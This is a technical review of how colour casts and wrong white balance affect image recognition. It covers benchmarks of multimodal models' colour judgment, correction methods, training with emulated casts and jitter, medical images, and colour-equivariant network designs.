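Newer assistants can often recognise a colour cast but are less reliable at measuring it. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (Yue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on computer-generated colour charts and patches. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the better-balanced of two charts in all 24 pairs and always named the cast correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 also named every cast correctly but chose the right chart in only 16 pairs.

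Yue and colleagues then asked the models to estimate the colour temperature of charts between 2700 and 10,000 K. GPT-5.4 was off by 715 K on average, Claude by 978 K and Gemini by 1,056 K. The five models with downloadable weights had average errors of 1,358 to 2,133 K. One of them, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, answered 5500 K for all 27 charts, although it had chosen correctly in all 24 pairs.

These averages are hard to interpret because an overestimate of 715 K is 78 mireds at 2700 K but only 7 at 10,000 K. Familiarity with the standard chart also helped some models. When Yue and colleagues replaced the chart's colours with random ones, GPT-5.4's error doubled to 1,417 K, while Claude's fell to 752 K.

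In the last test, the models named the colours of eight patches under five lights. They gave a patch the same name in 68% to 85% of cases, but a wrong name also counts as consistent if the model repeats it. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, called nearly every warm-toned patch brown. Even under neutral daylight, each model named only two or three of the eight patches correctly. For those patches, seven of the eight models had the same consistency score, 73%, so the newest models had no clear advantage. The test is small, and it may be unfair because a single patch without surroundings gives hardly any information about the light.

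Light also affects how shiny or metallic a surface looks. In *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) asked people and 12 vision-language models which of two computer-rendered objects had the same material as a third. When only the lighting changed, the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right 79.9% of the time and people were right 77.3% of the time. When only the shape changed, people did better, at 83.1% compared with 74.1%. The lighting came from six real environments that differed in more than colour, so the test does not isolate colour constancy.

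Models of similar size also differed considerably. Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged 60.9% across both kinds of change, the newer Qwen3-VL-32B 72.2% and Qwen3.8-27B 77.0%. LLaVA-1.6, with 34 billion parameters, averaged 49.9%, no better than guessing.

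## Does correcting the colours before recognition help?

Correcting a colour cast before recognition can restore most of the lost accuracy. In Afifi and Brown's test on camera-rendered photographs, AlexNet regained about two-thirds of what it had lost and SmallNet about nine-tenths. Correction also doesn't require retraining the network. But simple methods can make a photograph worse, and even a good method can remove colours that help to identify the subject.

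### Grey-world correction

The grey-world method scales the three colour channels until their averages are equal. If m_R, m_G and m_B are the average red, green and blue values of the image, the gain for channel k is

g_k = (m_R + m_G + m_B) / (3 m_k)

Suppose a photograph of a mixed scene has an orange cast, with average red, green and blue values of (0.6, 0.5, 0.4). Dividing the mean of the three, 0.5, by each value gives gains of 0.83, 1 and 1.25. These gains correctly change a grey card's values from (0.48, 0.40, 0.32) to (0.40, 0.40, 0.40).

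Now suppose rapeseed fills most of the frame in neutral light, and the averages are (0.75, 0.60, 0.15). The gains are 0.67, 0.83 and 3.33. They turn the flowers grey on average and change a grey card from its correct value of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) to a strong blue, (0.2, 0.25, 1.0). The correction adds a severe cast to a photograph that had none.

*Convolutional Color Constancy* (2015) replaced the grey-world assumption with a model trained to distinguish well-balanced images from badly balanced ones. This improved results on standard benchmarks by nearly 40%.

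Grey-world has a second problem with finished photographs, because no set of three gains can undo a colour cast after photo-finishing. Afifi and Brown tried such corrections and found the results inadequate. In their published examples, AlexNet misclassified several tinted photographs of dogs both before and after grey-world correction, and classified them correctly only after a learned, nonlinear correction.

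### Learned correction of finished photographs

The nonlinear correction, from *When Color Constancy Goes Wrong* by Afifi and colleagues, is the method the emulator is based on. It matches images and blends matrices in the same way, but most of its 62,535 example photographs have the wrong white balance, and its matrices correct it. Each matrix has 11 terms per colour rather than the emulator's nine, the extra two being a constant and the product of the red, green and blue values.

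Afifi and colleagues compared eight kinds of matrix, with between 3 and 34 terms, and the 11-term version gave the smallest errors. A matrix with too few terms can't account for the camera's nonlinear processing, while one with too many may fit peculiarities of the example images.

Three gains could not correct both the grey patch and the white bridge in the blue-tinted photograph of a bridge. The learned correction changed the patch to (120, 121, 119) and the bridge to (208, 212, 214), close to the values of (121, 121, 121) and (213, 213, 213) in the camera's own well-balanced version.

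Afifi and colleagues also compared their method with correction using three gains measured from a grey patch in each scene. This was a demanding comparison because an automatic method has to estimate those gains without the patch. The learned method still had smaller errors, especially on photographs from cameras that were not among its training examples. In a separate test, 35 people chose which of the two results looked closer to the well-balanced photograph, and they picked the learned correction about 94% of the time.

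Neural networks have since reduced the errors further. The network in Afifi and Brown's *Deep White-Balance Editing* corrects a small copy of the photograph. The method then fits an 11-term matrix to the change and applies it to the full-sized original. Predicting the matrix directly worked less well in preliminary tests, because small errors in its entries could cause obvious colour errors.

*Perception-Inspired Color Space Design for Photo White Balance Editing* describes a network from 2025 that learns its own colour space. Ordinary colour spaces that separate brightness from hue and saturation use a fixed formula for brightness. Here the formula is

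Y = aR + bG + cB

and training sets the weights a, b and c. Training also stretches or compresses parts of the brightness, hue and saturation scales. The network corrects the image in this space and converts it back to sRGB.

The table gives the mean colour difference from the well-balanced version, on the Delta E 2000 scale. The familiar cameras are those in the training collection, but the test scenes are new. The unfamiliar cameras are four phones and an Olympus camera. Cube+ is a separate collection of 10,242 rendered images. WBFlow, another neural method, converts the finished photograph into an imitation of a raw image before correcting it.

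| Method | Familiar cameras | Unfamiliar cameras | Cube+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoshop's automatic colour correction | 10.06 | 11.71 | Not tested |
| Three gains from a grey patch | 4.69 | 8.53 | Not tested |
| Blended matrices (2019) | 3.58 | 5.60 | 5.68 |
| *Deep White-Balance Editing* (2020) | 3.77 | 4.90 | 4.59 |
| WBFlow | 3.13 | 4.64 | 4.28 |
| Learned colour space (2025) | 2.79 | 4.55 | 4.41 |

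Between 2019 and 2025, the error on unfamiliar cameras fell by about a fifth. Most of that improvement came with the 2020 network, and the 2025 method is not the best on Cube+. The remaining differences are still visible side by side. But these figures measure only colour accuracy, and a network may not need exact colours to give the right label.

### How much accuracy does correction restore?

Afifi and Brown tested the 2019 correction on their camera-rendered set, using networks trained on either unaltered CIFAR-10 images or CIFAR-10 images corrected in the same way. The table shows top-1 accuracy.

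| Network | Training images | Good automatic white balance | Wrong white balance | Wrong, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Unaltered | 79.2% | 73.4% | 77.2% |
| AlexNet | Corrected | 78.4% | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| SmallNet | Unaltered | 46.7% | 40.4% | 46.1% |
| SmallNet | Corrected | 49.6% | 47.1% | 49.2% |

For the networks trained on unaltered images, correcting the test photographs restored 3.8 of the 5.8 points that AlexNet had lost and 5.7 of the 6.3 that SmallNet had lost. The test set contained so few separate scenes that the difference between the two networks may be due to chance. Most of the loss was reversible in both networks, even though the correction used only the finished photographs.

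The test probably favoured the correction. The correction method's example images and the test photographs both came from Adobe Camera Raw, so the casts and photo-finishing in the test resembled those in the examples. A phone with its own processing, or a green LED, could produce casts that the method corrects less well.

Correction could also harm photographs that were already well balanced. Afifi and Brown expect it to barely alter them, because the example collection includes images that are close to correctly balanced. However, they don't report an unchanged network's accuracy on well-balanced photographs after correction.

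That figure matters because most photographs have no serious colour cast. Suppose one photograph in twenty has errors like those in the test. Correcting these would raise AlexNet's accuracy over all photographs by 3.8 × 0.05 = 0.19 points. If the correction also lowered accuracy on the other nineteen by 0.2 points, that loss would cancel the gain. Correcting every image makes most sense where casts are common, such as in a collection of old indoor photographs.

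The 2019 method took less than 1.5 seconds to process a 12-megapixel photograph on an ordinary processor, and its correction step took 0.12 seconds on a graphics card. That is fast enough to sort a photo library but could be too slow for video, unless the system reuses one correction over many frames.

### Correcting the training images as well

Correcting any colour casts in the training images should give the network more consistent examples. With both training and test images corrected, AlexNet's accuracy on the camera-rendered set rose from 77.2% to 78.4%, and SmallNet's from 46.1% to 49.2%. SmallNet trained on corrected images therefore did better on corrected photographs than the original SmallNet did on photographs with good automatic white balance.

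When testing on the emulated sets, Afifi and Brown corrected only the training images, because the correction and the emulator work so similarly that correcting the test images would have made the test too easy. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Network and score | Original test images: ordinary → corrected training | Emulated casts: ordinary → corrected training |
|---|---|---|
| SmallNet, CIFAR-10, accuracy | 79.9 → 80.1 | 65.5 → 68.3 |
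| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, accuracy | 93.3 → 93.2 | 79.7 → 81.1 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100, accuracy | 76.8 → 75.7 | 52.6 → 54.3 |
| SegNet, ADE20K, IoU | 20.8 → 21.0 | 18.0 → 19.7 |
| SegNet, ADE20K, pixel accuracy | 60.3 → 60.5 | 55.7 → 57.9 |

SegNet regained about 60% of its lost IoU, reaching 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its test images still had their colour casts. The classifiers regained only 7% to 19% of their lost accuracy.

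It is surprising that training on corrected images helped at all, because removing casts leaves a network with fewer examples of them, which should make it less robust to them. Photo-finishing may explain the benefit. The correction aims to reproduce the Adobe Standard style, which half of the emulated images also imitate. Correcting the training images may therefore have brought their tones and contrast closer to those of the test images, apart from any effect on white balance.

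The results on the original test images fit this explanation, since those images have many different styles and accuracy on them either barely changed or fell. SmallNet's gain on well-balanced Adobe renderings, from 46.7% to 49.6%, also fits, but AlexNet's small loss on the same renderings, from 79.2% to 78.4%, does not. Rendering the test photographs in a style unlike Adobe's would help separate the two effects.

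### Neutral colours or useful ones?

All of these methods are designed to make greys neutral, but a recognition network may do better with images that are not fully neutral. *Learning Camera-Agnostic White-Balance Preferences* points out that commercial cameras are often tuned for pleasing colours instead of strictly neutral ones. Web photographs used to train networks therefore probably include many that keep some of the warmth of lamplight or sunset, and a perfectly neutral version could be less similar to this training data.

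One alternative is to train the correction to improve recognition directly. *Learning Illuminant Estimation from Object Recognition* (2018) does this for photographs of vegetables, where colour helps to separate the classes. It first trains a recognition network without random colour changes, then adds a second network in front that estimates the colour of the light and corrects the image. The two networks train together on images with random colour changes. The only feedback is whether the final label is right, so the correction network needs no measurements of the light's true colour. However, it could learn a correction that works well for these vegetables and this recognition network but poorly for other objects or networks.

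### Searching for the most typical version

Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) present FoCal, a method that needs no additional training, in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*. FoCal makes many versions of an image, scores how typical each one looks, and gives the most typical to the recognition network. The paper also applies it to rotated objects, unusual viewpoints and changes in contrast.

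For a photograph x and a set T of possible changes, FoCal chooses

t* = arg min over t in T of [γ₁ E_CLIP(t(x)) + γ₂ E_diff(t(x))]

Each E is an energy, a score that should be low for typical images, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much the two scores count. The first energy uses CLIP's similarity s_c between the image and the name of each class c:

E_CLIP = mean of s_c − 0.5 × largest s_c

An image has a low energy if it resembles one class strongly and the others weakly. Suppose one version of a photograph has similarities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.12 to three classes. Its energy is the mean similarity minus half the highest, or 0.19 − 0.15 = 0.04. Another version, with similarities of 0.24, 0.21 and 0.18, has an energy of 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09. FoCal selects the first version because CLIP associates it more clearly with a single class.

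FoCal computes the second energy with a diffusion model. It adds noise to the image and measures the model's error in predicting that noise. This error should be smaller for images like those in the model's training data.

Trying every combination of colour gains would take too long, so FoCal uses Bayesian optimisation. It starts with 15 versions, nine on a regular grid and six chosen at random. It then fits a smooth surface to their energies and uses it to choose the next version, favouring gains where the surface predicts low energy or where few versions have been tried. After 20 such steps, it keeps the version with the lowest energy out of the 35 it has tried.

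FoCal raised CLIP's accuracy on colour-shifted images from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by 9.9% on average and by nearly 15% for the larger shifts. These appear to be percentage points, since Singhal and colleagues report their other gains that way. They left the diffusion model out of this test to save computing time, so the whole gain came from CLIP's own scores.

Correction could help less on real white-balance errors. Singhal and colleagues tinted finished images with one gain per colour channel, and FoCal searched for three such gains to undo the tint. A real cast is harder to reverse because of the camera's photo-finishing. The test shifts were also very strong, changing red and blue relative to green by a factor of up to 2.7 in either direction. In the earlier example, confusing lamplight with daylight changed red by a factor of only 1.6 and blue by 0.75. The test shifts were also as likely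 to go towards green or magenta as towards orange or blue.

Processing the 35 versions in the search takes about 35 times as much computation as a single CLIP prediction, and Singhal and colleagues' unoptimised program took 5.2 seconds per image on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. They suggest running the search only on images that seem to need it. For rotation, they could distinguish upright images from rotated ones with 95% accuracy by quickly comparing energies, but they did not report a similar check for colour.

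Such a check would also protect ordinary photographs. When FoCal searched for the best rotation of ImageNet pictures that were already upright, CLIP's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 75.2%. A colour search could make similar mistakes, such as turning an unusual blue flower into a more typical pink one.

FoCal is much less accurate than specialised methods at estimating the colour of the light. In an appendix, Singhal and colleagues compare median angular errors on a standard dataset:

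| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Supervised estimator from 2017 | 1.3° |
| FoCal, with CLIP and a diffusion model | 6.4° |
| Grey-world | 9.97° |

Singhal and colleagues also limited FoCal's search in this test to a fairly narrow range of lights, which ruled out some large errors. They attribute the gap to FoCal looking for typical images rather than neutral ones. A photo of a warmly lit living room can look typical and still be several degrees from neutral. CLIP's accuracy still improved, so a correction does not have to be neutral to help recognition. But the recognition and angular-error tests used different images and settings, so they don't show whether the supervised estimator would have helped CLIP more.

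### Correction compared with retraining

For a related task, *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models* compared correction with changes to training. Its networks take one photograph of a room and estimate the light arriving from every direction. Augmented-reality software can use this estimate to add a virtual sofa whose colours and shadows match the room.

The researchers photographed 78 indoor scenes with ten of a camera's white-balance settings, including automatic. They then tried four ways of making a lighting network less sensitive to the setting:

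- adding a penalty for colour errors during training
- training on images with randomly changed illuminants
- correcting the input photograph with the network from *Deep White-Balance Editing*, at test time only
- correcting the photographs during both training and testing

Correcting the colours only at test time gave the smallest colour errors. Correcting them during training too gave larger errors, but still smaller than the original network's. The colour penalty and the random illuminants both increased the errors. As the white balance moved further from the automatic setting, errors grew for the original network and the two methods without correction, but stayed much more stable for the networks with corrected inputs.

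The virtual sofa has to match the photograph the user sees, including its colour cast. After estimating the light from the corrected photograph, the method therefore adds the cast back to that estimate, using the 3 × 3 matrix that best maps the corrected photograph to the original. Classification doesn't need this step because it outputs a label, which has no colour to match.

Test-time correction also helped three other lighting estimators without retraining, although the improvement was less noticeable for two of them. The result may not carry over fully to recognition, because a lighting network has to output colours, so a cast in the photograph can pass straight into its output, while a classifier can often use shape. The disappointing results from retraining may also be partly due to the network's design, which is of a type known to train unreliably. In Afifi and Brown's test, by contrast,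 correcting both the training and test images worked better than correcting only the test images.

### Medical images

Correction is riskier in medicine because the colour of tissue can be part of the evidence for a diagnosis. But hospitals use different cameras and lights, so images of the same condition can vary in colour for reasons unrelated to the patient.

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) studied this problem with photographs of the retina. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it mainly in the shape of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Of the study's three main datasets, one is a saturated orange-red, another is yellow-brown, and the third is darker and redder.

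Rahman and colleagues trained five kinds of network on each dataset and tested them on the other two. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen eye with glaucoma a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without colour correction, the average AUC was 0.913 on new images from the same dataset but 0.702 on the other datasets.

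The networks were then retrained with four kinds of colour correction, applied to both the training and test images. Sensitivity is the share of eyes with glaucoma that the networks detected, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that they classified as healthy.

| Correction | AUC on other datasets | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.702 | 72.6% | 50.6% |
| Grey-world | 0.696 | 71.5% | 50.7% |
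| Stronger local contrast in lightness | 0.712 | 68.9% | 55.9% |
| Local background subtracted | 0.733 | 68.8% | 61.5% |
| Matched to reference colours | 0.755 | 65.3% | 67.4% |

The best correction matches each image to reference values from the training dataset. It works in CIELAB. For a pixel value x in any of the three channels, the new value is

x′ = (x − μ) × σ_ref / σ + μ_ref

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel in the image, and μ_ref and σ_ref are the averages of these values over the training images. Suppose the yellow–blue channel of a retinal image has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and the reference values are 25 and 8. A pixel value of 50 then becomes (50 − 40) × 0.8 + 25 = 33. The retina keeps its pattern but takes on the typical colour of the training images instead of turning grey.

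Grey-world also gives every image the same average colour, but it did not improve the AUC. Differences in average colour may therefore have been only a small part of the problem. Reference matching also adjusts lightness, contrast and the spread of colours, any of which could explain its advantage. Grey-world may also have degraded the images somewhat. A retina contains very little blue, so the method has to amplify the blue channel heavily, along with its noise.

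Reference matching recovered only a quarter of the AUC lost between datasets. Per 100 healthy eyes, false alarms fell from about 49 to 33, but per 100 eyes with glaucoma, missed cases rose from about 27 to 35. For a screening programme, the extra missed cases could outweigh the drop in false alarms. A different decision threshold could reduce missed cases but would increase false alarms. Stronger random colour changes during training gave an AUC of 0.754, almost the same as reference matching, but missed even more glaucoma cases, with a sensitivity of 60.7%.

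The improvement also depended on the datasets. It averaged 0.110 when the networks were tested on the orange-red images, but only 0.016 and 0.033 on the other two sets. On a fourth dataset, every method scored close to chance. Even networks trained on that dataset did little better, so colour was probably not the main obstacle there.

Skin photographs could lose more from correction than retinal ones, because redness or an unusual colour can be a symptom. Suppose a close-up of healthy skin has average RGB values of (0.72, 0.54, 0.42), and one of inflamed skin has (0.78, 0.45, 0.39). Grey-world correction turns the first average into a grey of 0.56 and the second into a grey of 0.54, so the difference in redness almost disappears. A dark mole would still stand out from the skin around it, because the same gains apply to both, but a rash that fills the frame would lose its most obvious sign.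 Reference matching would have a similar effect, since it gives both photographs the same average colour. Placing a grey card next to the skin avoids the problem, because the correction can then use the card's colour instead of the patient's.

The same reasoning applies to any subject that fills the frame with its own colour, such as a diseased leaf or a field of rapeseed. In other cases, the colour of the light is the useful information. A network that sorts photographs into "sunset" and "midday" needs the orange light that a perfect correction would remove.

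## Can training or network design make a network tolerate colour errors, and at what cost?

Training on photographs with emulated colour casts makes a network much more tolerant of wrong white balance. On the camera-rendered test set, it restored 5.4 of the 5.8 points of accuracy that AlexNet lost, but it also lowered AlexNet's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR images by 0.7 to 3.3 points. Very strong colour jitter can also work, but partly by training the network to ignore colour, which is harmful when a task depends on colour. Some network designs build in tolerance of hue changes, which are different from colour casts.

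### Emulated casts and colour jitter

Afifi and Brown compared three ways of adding colour variation to the training images: RGB jitter, HSV jitter and their own emulator. Each method made ten altered copies of every image, and the networks trained on both the copies and the originals.

One pass through the larger training sets took about ten times as many steps, which could have given the networks trained on them an unfair advantage. Afifi and Brown therefore trained SmallNet and AlexNet for 300 passes without the copies and 30 with them, and SegNet for 110 passes without and 11 with. Every classifier trained for about 29,000 steps, and every version of SegNet for about 550,000.

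The table shows accuracy on the emulated test sets, in per cent.

| Training images | SmallNet, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 65.5 | 79.7 | 52.6 |
| With HSV jitter | 74.7 | 86.4 | 61.3 |
| With RGB jitter | 76.5 | 87.2 | 64.5 |
| With emulated casts | 78.6 | 88.9 | 67.0 |

Emulated casts gave the largest improvement in all three cases, but RGB jitter produced more than 80% of that improvement each time. Most of the benefit therefore came from strong colour variation in the training images, even when it looked nothing like a camera's colour errors.

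### Training and testing with the same emulator

These results are biased towards the emulator because it made both the training casts and the test casts. A network could have learned the emulator's inaccuracies as well as the real effects of wrong white balance. Afifi and Brown acknowledge that this is not ideal, but consider the emulated images realistic enough to represent real errors.

The camera-rendered test set is a fairer comparison because the emulator played no part in making it.

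| Training images | SmallNet, good white balance | SmallNet, wrong | AlexNet, good white balance | AlexNet, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 46.7% | 40.4% | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| With HSV jitter | 47.7% | 46.2% | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| With RGB jitter | 47.4% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| With emulated casts | 49.4% | 49.6% | 79.9% | 78.8% |

For AlexNet, the emulator's lead over RGB jitter shrank from 1.7 points on the emulated images to 0.9 on the camera-rendered ones, and its lead over HSV jitter shrank from 2.5 to 1.7. But there was also less accuracy to recover, because wrong white balance lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 13.6 points on the emulated images and only 5.8 on the camera-rendered ones. The lead over RGB jitter was about an eighth of the first loss and about a sixth of the second, so there is little sign that the circular test exaggerated the emulator's advantage.

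The 0.9-point advantage is uncertain because it corresponds to fewer than five of the 518 raw files, and Afifi and Brown do not report how much results vary between training runs. With SmallNet, the lead over RGB jitter was larger, at 2.1 points in both tests. The emulator, like the correction method, may also have benefited from using the same raw converter as the test photographs.

Correcting the test photographs as well did not improve the accuracy of networks trained on emulated colour casts. AlexNet's accuracy went from 78.8% to 78.7%, and SmallNet's fell from 49.6% to 48.4%. Correction is more useful when the network can't be retrained.

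### The cost on ordinary photographs

The next table shows accuracy on the unaltered CIFAR test images, in per cent.

| Network and images | Unaltered training | HSV jitter | RGB jitter | Emulated casts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNet, CIFAR-10 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 80.9 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 76.8 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.5 |

SmallNet improved slightly when trained with emulated casts, but AlexNet lost 3.3 points on CIFAR-100. Part of this drop may have occurred because all the networks trained for the same number of steps, so those trained with altered copies saw each original image only a tenth as often. Afifi and Brown note that they did not make full use of the extra images. Longer training might reduce the drop, but they did not test this.

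Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how common casts are. If the training lowers accuracy by c points on ordinary images and raises it by g points on images with casts, it improves overall accuracy when the share of images with casts is greater than

c / (c + g)

For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the training lowers accuracy by 3.3 points on photographs without the colour cast and raises it by 14.4 points on those with it. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 19% of photographs have the cast, since 3.3 / (3.3 + 14.4) is about 0.19. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 7%. If one photograph in twenty had the cast, the training would lower overall accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10 and by more than 2 points on CIFAR-100.

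Both networks improved on the camera-rendered photographs with good white balance. As with training on corrected images, the match in photo-finishing style may explain part of the gain.

### Jitter can harm segmentation

SegNet shows more clearly that the type of colour variation matters. All scores are percentages.

| Training images | IoU, original images | IoU, emulated casts | Pixel accuracy, original images | Pixel accuracy, emulated casts |
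|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 20.8 | 18.0 | 60.3 | 55.7 |
| With HSV jitter | 19.2 | 18.5 | 58.3 | 53.6 |
| With RGB jitter | 19.5 | 19.0 | 54.4 | 53.4 |
| With emulated casts | 20.2 | 19.9 | 59.7 | 58.1 |

Training with emulated colour casts raised pixel accuracy on tinted images by 2.4 points, while training with either kind of jitter lowered it by more than 2 points. RGB jitter also lowered pixel accuracy on the original images by 5.9 points, more than the 4.6 points the ordinary SegNet lost when images were tinted.

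The network trained with RGB jitter lost only 1 point of pixel accuracy under the colour casts, the smallest loss of the four networks. But it was less accurate without a cast than the ordinary network was with one, so its tolerance was of little use.

Jitter raised the IoU on tinted images but lowered pixel accuracy. This can happen if a network gets worse at large classes, such as wall and sky, and better at small ones.

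### Jitter based on the colours of real lights

Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, looked for a compromise between random jitter and a full emulator. They worked on self-supervised learning, in which a network first trains on unlabelled photographs, learning to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same photograph. A simple classifier then learns to name objects from those features. If the altered versions have random hues, the network must learn features that do not depend on hue.

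Planckian Jitter picks a colour temperature between 3000 and 15,000 K and uses Planck's law to calculate the colour of a glowing body at that temperature. It multiplies the image's red, green and blue channels by that colour, then changes the brightness and contrast. The tints therefore stay between orange and blue. Unlike the emulator, it tints a finished image using only three gains, so it leaves out the effects of photo-finishing.

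The table shows accuracy after training on CIFAR-100. Flowers-102 contains 102 kinds of flower, which often differ in colour. The images used here were only 32 pixels wide.

| Colour changes in training | CIFAR-100 | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Standard jitter, with random greyscale | 59.9% | 30.0% |
| Standard jitter, without greyscale | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Planckian Jitter | 47.3% | 42.8% |
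| Features from standard and Planckian networks combined | 63.5% | 51.7% |

Standard jitter, which includes turning some images grey, was the best single method for the general objects in CIFAR-100 and the worst for flowers. When Zini and colleagues left out the greyscale images, both effects disappeared. The greyscale images probably made the network rely more on shape and texture and less on the colours that would have helped it identify the flowers.

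Full-sized images gave a different result. With networks trained on ImageNet, standard jitter did better than Planckian Jitter on Flowers-102 (93.2% against 90.3%), perhaps because petals at that size show enough shape and texture to make colour less important. Planckian Jitter still did better on a texture dataset (77.4% against 71.4%). Combining the two sets of features was best on all five datasets tested at this size, but requires training and running two networks.

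Zini and colleagues also tested the networks under simulated lights of different colour temperatures. Accuracy with Planckian Jitter stayed almost constant between 4000 and 14,000 K, while accuracy with standard jitter fell as the light moved away from white. The test lights were of the same kind as the training lights, so this result is circular, like that of Afifi and Brown's first test.

### Sharing filters across hues

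Another approach is to build the tolerance into the network. A network is invariant to a change if its output stays the same, and equivariant if its output changes in a corresponding, predictable way. For an input x, a change T and a network layer Φ, these properties are

invariance: Φ(Tx) = Φ(x)

equivariance: Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x)

T′ is the corresponding change in the output. Ordinary convolutional layers are equivariant to movement, since an object that moves to the right produces the same responses further to the right.

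*Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues, 2023) extended this idea to hue. The network's first layer applies several versions of each filter, made by rotating the filter's weights around the grey axis, the line from black to white in RGB space. With three versions, each rotation is 120 degrees and moves the weights from one channel to the next.

The earlier red-detecting filter, with weights (1, −0.5, −0.5), then has a green version, (−0.5, 1, −0.5), and a blue version, (−0.5, −0.5, 1). For the reddish-brown pixel (0.55, 0.40, 0.35), the three responses are

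(0.175, −0.05, −0.125)

A hue rotation of 120 degrees turns the pixel into a green, (0.35, 0.55, 0.40), and the responses become

(−0.125, 0.175, −0.05)

These are the same three numbers, moved one place along. The network can therefore recognise a shape in a colour that was rare in training, and the position of the largest response still indicates the colour. If a later layer keeps only the largest of the three, a step called pooling, the result is 0.175 for both the brown and the green, so the network can no longer distinguish them.

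Lengyel and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with and without this design, then tested them on original images and on images with hues shifted around the whole colour wheel. In the version shown here, only the first two of the network's four stages use shared filters. CIConv is an earlier design whose first layer is meant to respond the same way in any light.

| Network | Flowers-102, original | Flowers-102, hue-shifted | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, hue-shifted |
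|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 13.4% | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| Shared filters | 68.4% | 33.3% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| CIConv | 68.7% | 59.0% | 65.8% | 64.6% |
| Ordinary, with colour jitter | 68.8% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Shared filters, with colour jitter | 71.7% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 68.7% |

Sharing filters across hue rotations helped, but colour jitter alone gave much better results under hue shifts and lowered accuracy on the original ImageNet images by only 0.3 points. The shared-filter design is equivariant only to hue rotations of 120 degrees, so accuracy on flowers peaked at those angles and fell between them. Jitter raised accuracy between the peaks, which explains why the two worked well together. The design kept the number of parameters about the same but roughly doubled the computation for ResNet-18, and nearly tripled it when used in all four stages.

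CIConv illustrates how full invariance can reduce accuracy. Hue shifts barely lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 75.3% to 74.9%. The ordinary network's accuracy fell further, from 93.7% to 85.3%, but was still higher than CIConv's on the shifted images.

Later designs made the equivariance more exact and extended it beyond hue. Rotating a filter by an angle other than 120 or 240 degrees can give values outside the valid RGB range. In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024) avoid this by shifting the hue of the image instead of the filter. They also built networks that are approximately equivariant to changes in saturation. One of these had an error rate of 16.1% on tissue images from a hospital not in the training data, compared with 28.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 28.8% for Lengyel and colleagues' design. The tissue images differed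 in saturation between hospitals, so this design suited them better than one based on hue.

Saturation is harder to handle than hue because it has a maximum. Adding 0.3 to saturations of 0.8 and 0.9 would take both past the limit of 1, and clipping them to 1 would erase the difference between them. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by representing saturation as a position on a circle, which has no end. This reduced the average error in saturation equivariance from 0.445 to less than 0.00001.

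### Why these designs do not remove a colour cast

A hue rotation leaves grey unchanged, but a cast tints it. All three versions of the example filter give 0 for the neutral grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Under the earlier orange cast, the grey becomes (0.6, 0.5, 0.35), and the responses are

(0.175, 0.025, −0.2)

Reordering three zeros cannot produce these numbers. Pooling does not help either, because the largest response rises from 0 to 0.175. Good results under hue shifts are therefore weak evidence of how these networks would perform with wrong white balance.

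A better match comes from Cotogni and Cusano (2022), in *Offset equivariant networks and their applications*. Their networks work with the logarithms of the channel values, which turn the gains of a white-balance error into additions:

log(gx) = log g + log x

Log g, the logarithm of a channel's gain, cancels when a filter subtracts the logarithms of two neighbouring pixels in that channel. An offset-equivariant network can keep some information about the gain, because adding the same amount to every input in a channel changes the network's output by that amount.

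This is useful for estimating the illuminant. When the light changes, the estimate changes by the same amount on the logarithmic scale, so a lamp would not produce a larger error than daylight in the same scene. The guarantee holds for a raw image under the diagonal model, but not after photo-finishing.

### Removing colour altogether

Greyscale conversion removes most of a colour cast but not all of it. With the common formula 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, the tinted grey in the example becomes 0.51 instead of 0.50, a difference that should hardly matter. However, a cast can also change how bright coloured objects look relative to each other. The same orange cast raises the greyscale value of a red surface (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) from 0.32 to 0.35 and lowers that of a blue one (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) from 0.25 to 0.24.

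How much accuracy a network loses without colour depends on whether it was trained without colour. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette compared ResNets trained on colour and greyscale versions of six datasets, and the error rates differed by at most about 1 percentage point, in either direction. This agrees with the small losses that Mütze and colleagues found on Cityscapes. A network trained in colour does much worse on grey images than on colour ones. In *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026), a ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.9% to 62.4%.

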